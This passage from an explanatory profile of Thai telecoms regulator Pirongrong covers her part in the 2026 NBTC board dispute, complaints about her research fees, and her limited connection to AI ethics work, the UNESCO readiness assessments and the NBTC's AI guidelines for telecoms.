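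On 8 April 2025, the court that had convicted her two months earlier acquitted all five defendants. It held that the commissioners had acted within their authority and found no evidence of misconduct, as The Nation reported in *Court acquits 4 NBTC commissioners over removal of acting sec-gen* (2025). The acquittal has no direct bearing on the TrueID conviction, but it shows that the court would not convict a commissioner simply because a decision had hurt someone.

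### The board dispute of 2026

Pirongrong publicly took part in the dispute over whether Sarana was still chairman. On 4 September 2026 she sent an urgent memo to the NBTC's secretary-general, asking the Office to arrange a meeting of the remaining commissioners that day or within the following week. She said the board had been unable to hold a lawful meeting for more than a month and that business was piling up.

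Her argument relied on a 31 August order in which the Supreme Administrative Court told the lower court to hear Sarana's suit against the selection committee. The order was a procedural success for him, but according to Pirongrong it also confirmed that the committee's ruling was binding from 22 July, when he received it. No court had suspended the ruling, so he could not act as chairman in the meantime. Section 20 of the NBTC's founding Act lets the other commissioners carry on if at least four remain, and there were six.

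Both Bangkokbiznews and Thairath, in *"Pirongrong" Urgently Sends Letter to NBTC Secretary Demanding Meeting* (2026), reported that the Office did not put her meeting on that day's schedule. By 25 September, when Sarana lost his suit in the Central Administrative Court, 12 board meetings had not taken place as planned and 233 items were pending, according to Bangkokbiznews (September 2026).

Five days later she and Supat sent another urgent memo, asking for a meeting on 1 or 2 October. They argued that after the court's decision Sarana had no power to call one himself. Post Today (September 2026) names the recipient as Trairat, evidently the official whose removal she had supported in 2023.

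The Supreme Administrative Court's order of 27 November further supported her position. Bangkokbiznews reported that the court said the selection committee's ruling remained in force, Sarana could not continue to act while the case was pending, and the other commissioners could carry on without him. Bangkokbiznews reported on 2 December that Sarana still disagreed.

Her legal argument was therefore stronger by the end of November than when she first made it. But Sarana and the Office were not entirely to blame for the backlog, since his colleagues had stayed away from the meeting he called in October.

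### The complaints about research fees

The two complaints made in December 2026 are requests for an investigation into fees Pirongrong allegedly received from Nakhon Pathom Rajabhat University. In one, Kittinan Khamkhun asked the prime minister to refer the matter to whichever body has the power to examine it. The complaint against Sarana took a similar route, from the prime minister's office to other agencies and finally to the selection committee.

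The Sarana case could also affect how an investigator reads the law. In September, the Central Administrative Court found that Sarana's earnings from medical practice fell within the Act's list of disqualifications, and Pirongrong relied on that judgment when she said he could no longer call meetings. A broad reading of the same provision could count against her too. But much would depend on details such as what she did for the university and whether she had a contract.

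According to Bangkokbiznews' report of 4 December, which includes no reply from Pirongrong, no breach has been established.

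## Her connection with AI ethics and UNESCO's assessment of Thailand

Pirongrong has said little about AI in public. Searches in Thai and English up to early December 2026 found only one statement with a known date, made at a media event in 2024. They found no evidence that she had a role in UNESCO's assessment of how ready Thailand is to use AI ethically. She did work on an earlier UNESCO assessment with a confusingly similar name, which covered the Thai internet.

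### AI in the newsroom

The statement comes from "AI Horizons: The Future of Media", an event that Thai PBS held in Bangkok from 28 to 30 November 2024. Thai PBS is the public broadcaster whose founding law she had worked on in 2007. According to Thai PBS World's *AI disruption and the future of media* (2024), Pirongrong called for a centralised framework for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) in the Thai media. She wanted proper supervision whenever anyone develops such tools for newsrooms. Above all, she wanted the media to agree on core values, including transparency, accountability and openness to public scrutiny.

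She also noted that foreign media often combine open-source and closed-source AI models. A newsroom can run an open-source model on its own computers, but it usually has to use a closed one through its owner. The choice affects who handles unpublished material and how thoroughly outsiders can check the system.

Thai PBS World paraphrases her, so it's hard to tell what she meant by "centralised". She could have meant rules from a regulator such as the NBTC, or a code the media would write for themselves. The second fits better with her call for a collective effort and her earlier objections to giving officials discretion over content. But someone would still have to enforce a shared code, and Thai PBS World doesn't report who that would be.

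Cofact, a Thai fact-checking group, later made more detailed proposals in its *Summary of Proposals for the UNESCO* (2025). Pirongrong had no known part in them. Cofact asks news organisations to write and enforce their own ethical guidelines, and suggests they set up internal working groups to review how they use AI. It also wants news producers to be able to stop AI developers from training models on their articles without permission. Separate guidelines would let each newsroom adapt the rules to its own work, but readers would find them harder to compare than a single framework.

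The searches found no dated statement by Pirongrong on deepfakes, recommendation algorithms, or what platforms that use AI owe their users. Her IIC profile doesn't list AI among her research interests either. The closest topic it lists is echo chambers, where people mostly meet views like their own. Recommendation algorithms can help create them, but so can people's own choices about whom to follow, so the topic alone doesn't show that she has studied the algorithms.

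She is also connected with research on data governance, the laws and practices that determine who can collect and use data. LIRNEasia's *Thailand Archives* names her as a senior research fellow in connection with a regional project on the subject. In Thailand, the project examines how the state, companies and civil society influence access to data and its use, and whether this helps or harms democracy. This research is close to her early work on the population register. It is also relevant to AI, which depends on data, but it is not evidence of a separate body of work on AI ethics.

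### Two UNESCO assessments

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) uses a questionnaire to assess how prepared a country is to apply the recommendation. Thailand first used it for UNESCO's *Thailand Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025), which draws on consultations, surveys and interviews with more than 30 institutions in government, universities, business and civil society.

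The assessment has five dimensions:

- legal and regulatory
- social and cultural
- scientific and educational
- economic
- technical and infrastructural

Two Thai state bodies, the National Science and Technology Development Agency (NSTDA) and its electronics and computing centre, NECTEC, led the work, gathered data and coordinated the other agencies. The Thailand Development Research Institute (TDRI), a policy institute in Bangkok, consulted stakeholders, analysed policy and helped develop the recommendations. The European Union provided funding.

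The report's acknowledgements do not name Pirongrong, but this is weak evidence that she did not contribute. They list only four individuals, all UNESCO officials, and include a statement that it was impossible to list every contributor. The NBTC appears in the report's list of abbreviations but not among the agencies acknowledged by name. Pirongrong could have been interviewed as a commissioner or as a scholar, but no source found shows that she was.

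The launch events don't show a connection between Pirongrong and the assessment. UNESCO held its third Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in Bangkok in June 2025, and TDRI published its summary of the Thai assessment on 26 June. The Nation's *Thailand unveils AI ethics centre, pledges major investment at UNESCO forum* (2025) covers the prime minister's speech at the forum on 25 June and does not mention Pirongrong.

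The earlier assessment used UNESCO's ROAM-X indicators, which cover rights, openness, accessibility and multistakeholder participation on a country's internet, along with cross-cutting issues. UNESCO states in its key findings that Pirongrong and Arthit Suriyawongkul (misspelled in the text) of the Thai Netizen Network collected the initial data. Simon Ellis developed the final report. Pirongrong therefore helped supply the evidence, but the conclusions are not necessarily hers.

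| | ROAM-X | RAM |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The country's internet | Readiness for ethical AI |
| Date in Thailand | Assessment from 2018 to 2020 | Report published in 2025 |
| Main contributors | Pirongrong and Arthit (initial data), Simon Ellis (final report) | NSTDA and NECTEC, with TDRI |
| UNESCO field | Communication and information | Social and human sciences |
| Pirongrong's part | Collected initial data | None known |

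AI was at most a minor topic in the publicity for the internet assessment. UN Thailand's *Assessing internet development in Thailand* mentions AI only as one of the digital tools businesses were adopting.

She may also appear in one project and not the other because the two belong to different UNESCO fields. Her committee work for the agency between 2001 and 2006 concerned media and freedom of expression, so all her UNESCO work with known dates is in communication.

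### Findings close to her research

The legal part of the AI assessment, which also covers online safety and speech, is closest to Pirongrong's subjects. According to TDRI's *Thailand AI Readiness Assessment Report 2025* (2025), Thailand has a national AI strategy for 2022 to 2027 but no law specific to AI. Instead, several public bodies have issued ethics guidelines for different audiences, such as company executives and academic researchers.

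Much therefore depends on the Personal Data Protection Act of 2019, which lets people see, correct and erase data about themselves, move it elsewhere, restrict its use and withdraw consent. But UNESCO found no explicit right to refuse an automated decision. If a lender's software rejects an application, for example, the applicant can have a wrong figure corrected but has no clear right under the Act to insist that a person decide instead.

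Public services are also not required to tell people when AI plays a part in a decision. Someone who doesn't know that AI was involved is unlikely to challenge it.

Public understanding of the Act also seems weak. UNESCO cites a survey in which 87.8 percent of people had heard of it but only 3.72 percent understood it well. Pirongrong and Sopark's privacy survey had also measured awareness, but these figures show that awareness can be a poor guide to whether people could use their rights.

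Complaints to the data protection authority rose from 204 in the year ending September 2023 to 616 the next year, and reports of data breaches roughly doubled, from 175 to 355. UNESCO suggests that public awareness may be growing, though more violations could also explain the increases.

The assessment found a similar gap in algorithmic accountability, the ability to establish how an automated system reached a result and who must answer for it. A royal decree requires digital platforms to disclose the main parameters of their algorithms, but Thailand has no general legal system for classifying AI by risk, assigning responsibility or compensating people for harm. Users might therefore learn which factors a platform's algorithm uses but have no way to contest the result.

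Thai procurement law also doesn't require ethical or human rights checks on AI systems bought for public services. UNESCO recommends procurement guidelines, a framework for assessing high-risk systems and stronger legal safeguards for human rights.

State agencies led the assessment, so it is not fully independent, but these findings are more critical than one might expect. NSTDA had written one of the ethics guidelines under review, and its parent ministry had helped develop the national AI strategy. Yet according to the report, the strategy has no proper mechanism for evaluating its progress.

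By August 2026 the government was considering a partial remedy. The Electronic Transactions Development Agency, which oversees digital platforms, was consulting on new obligations for them, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Issues AI Guidelines for Telecom Services* (2026) and a later notice on the same page. Users significantly affected by an automated decision would be able to ask for an explanation, request human review and contest the result. Platforms would also have to label AI-generated content visibly and in machine-readable form.

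Another proposal concerns content removal, which Pirongrong studied in her work on intermediary liability. Platforms would have to review reports of illegal content case by case, explain removals and offer an internal appeal. That could discourage them from deleting lawful posts just to be safe. All these measures were preliminary, and they would apply to digital platform services, so people would not gain a general right to challenge automated decisions by government offices.

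### The NBTC's AI guidelines for telecoms

Pirongrong's own regulator had published guidelines on AI on 2 July 2026. They are not binding, and they apply only to companies with telecoms licences and only when those companies use AI to provide their licensed services. Tilleke & Gibbins lists six principles:

- compliance with law, ethics and international standards
- fairness
- security and privacy
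- transparency
- accountability
- reliability

The most concrete advice concerns customers. A company should tell them when they are dealing with a chatbot or voicebot and let them switch to a human. It should also warn them when an AI recommendation may affect their decisions and keep a channel open for complaints.

Under the guidelines, a committee or designated officer in each company should oversee its use of AI. The guidelines cover each system from design to retirement and call for a risk analysis before development, tests for reliability and fairness, and human oversight. Companies should also check outside suppliers and write the suppliers' responsibilities into contracts. The NBTC leaves companies some discretion over how much they disclose to consumers, which should depend on the risk.

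The guidelines would not directly apply to an unlicensed streaming platform, such as TrueID at the time of the 2023 letter, even if it used AI to recommend programmes. They don't cover newsrooms either, so they are not the framework for the media that Pirongrong had called for in 2024.

She was a commissioner when the NBTC published them, but no source found shows that she drafted, proposed, voted on or otherwise contributed to them. Her best-documented work there is in broadcasting. The regulator may have been consulting on AI for some months before it published them. *AI Regulatory Framework in Telecommunications Under the NBTC’s supervision*, a journal article, cites material presented at an NBTC focus group on 20 January 2026.
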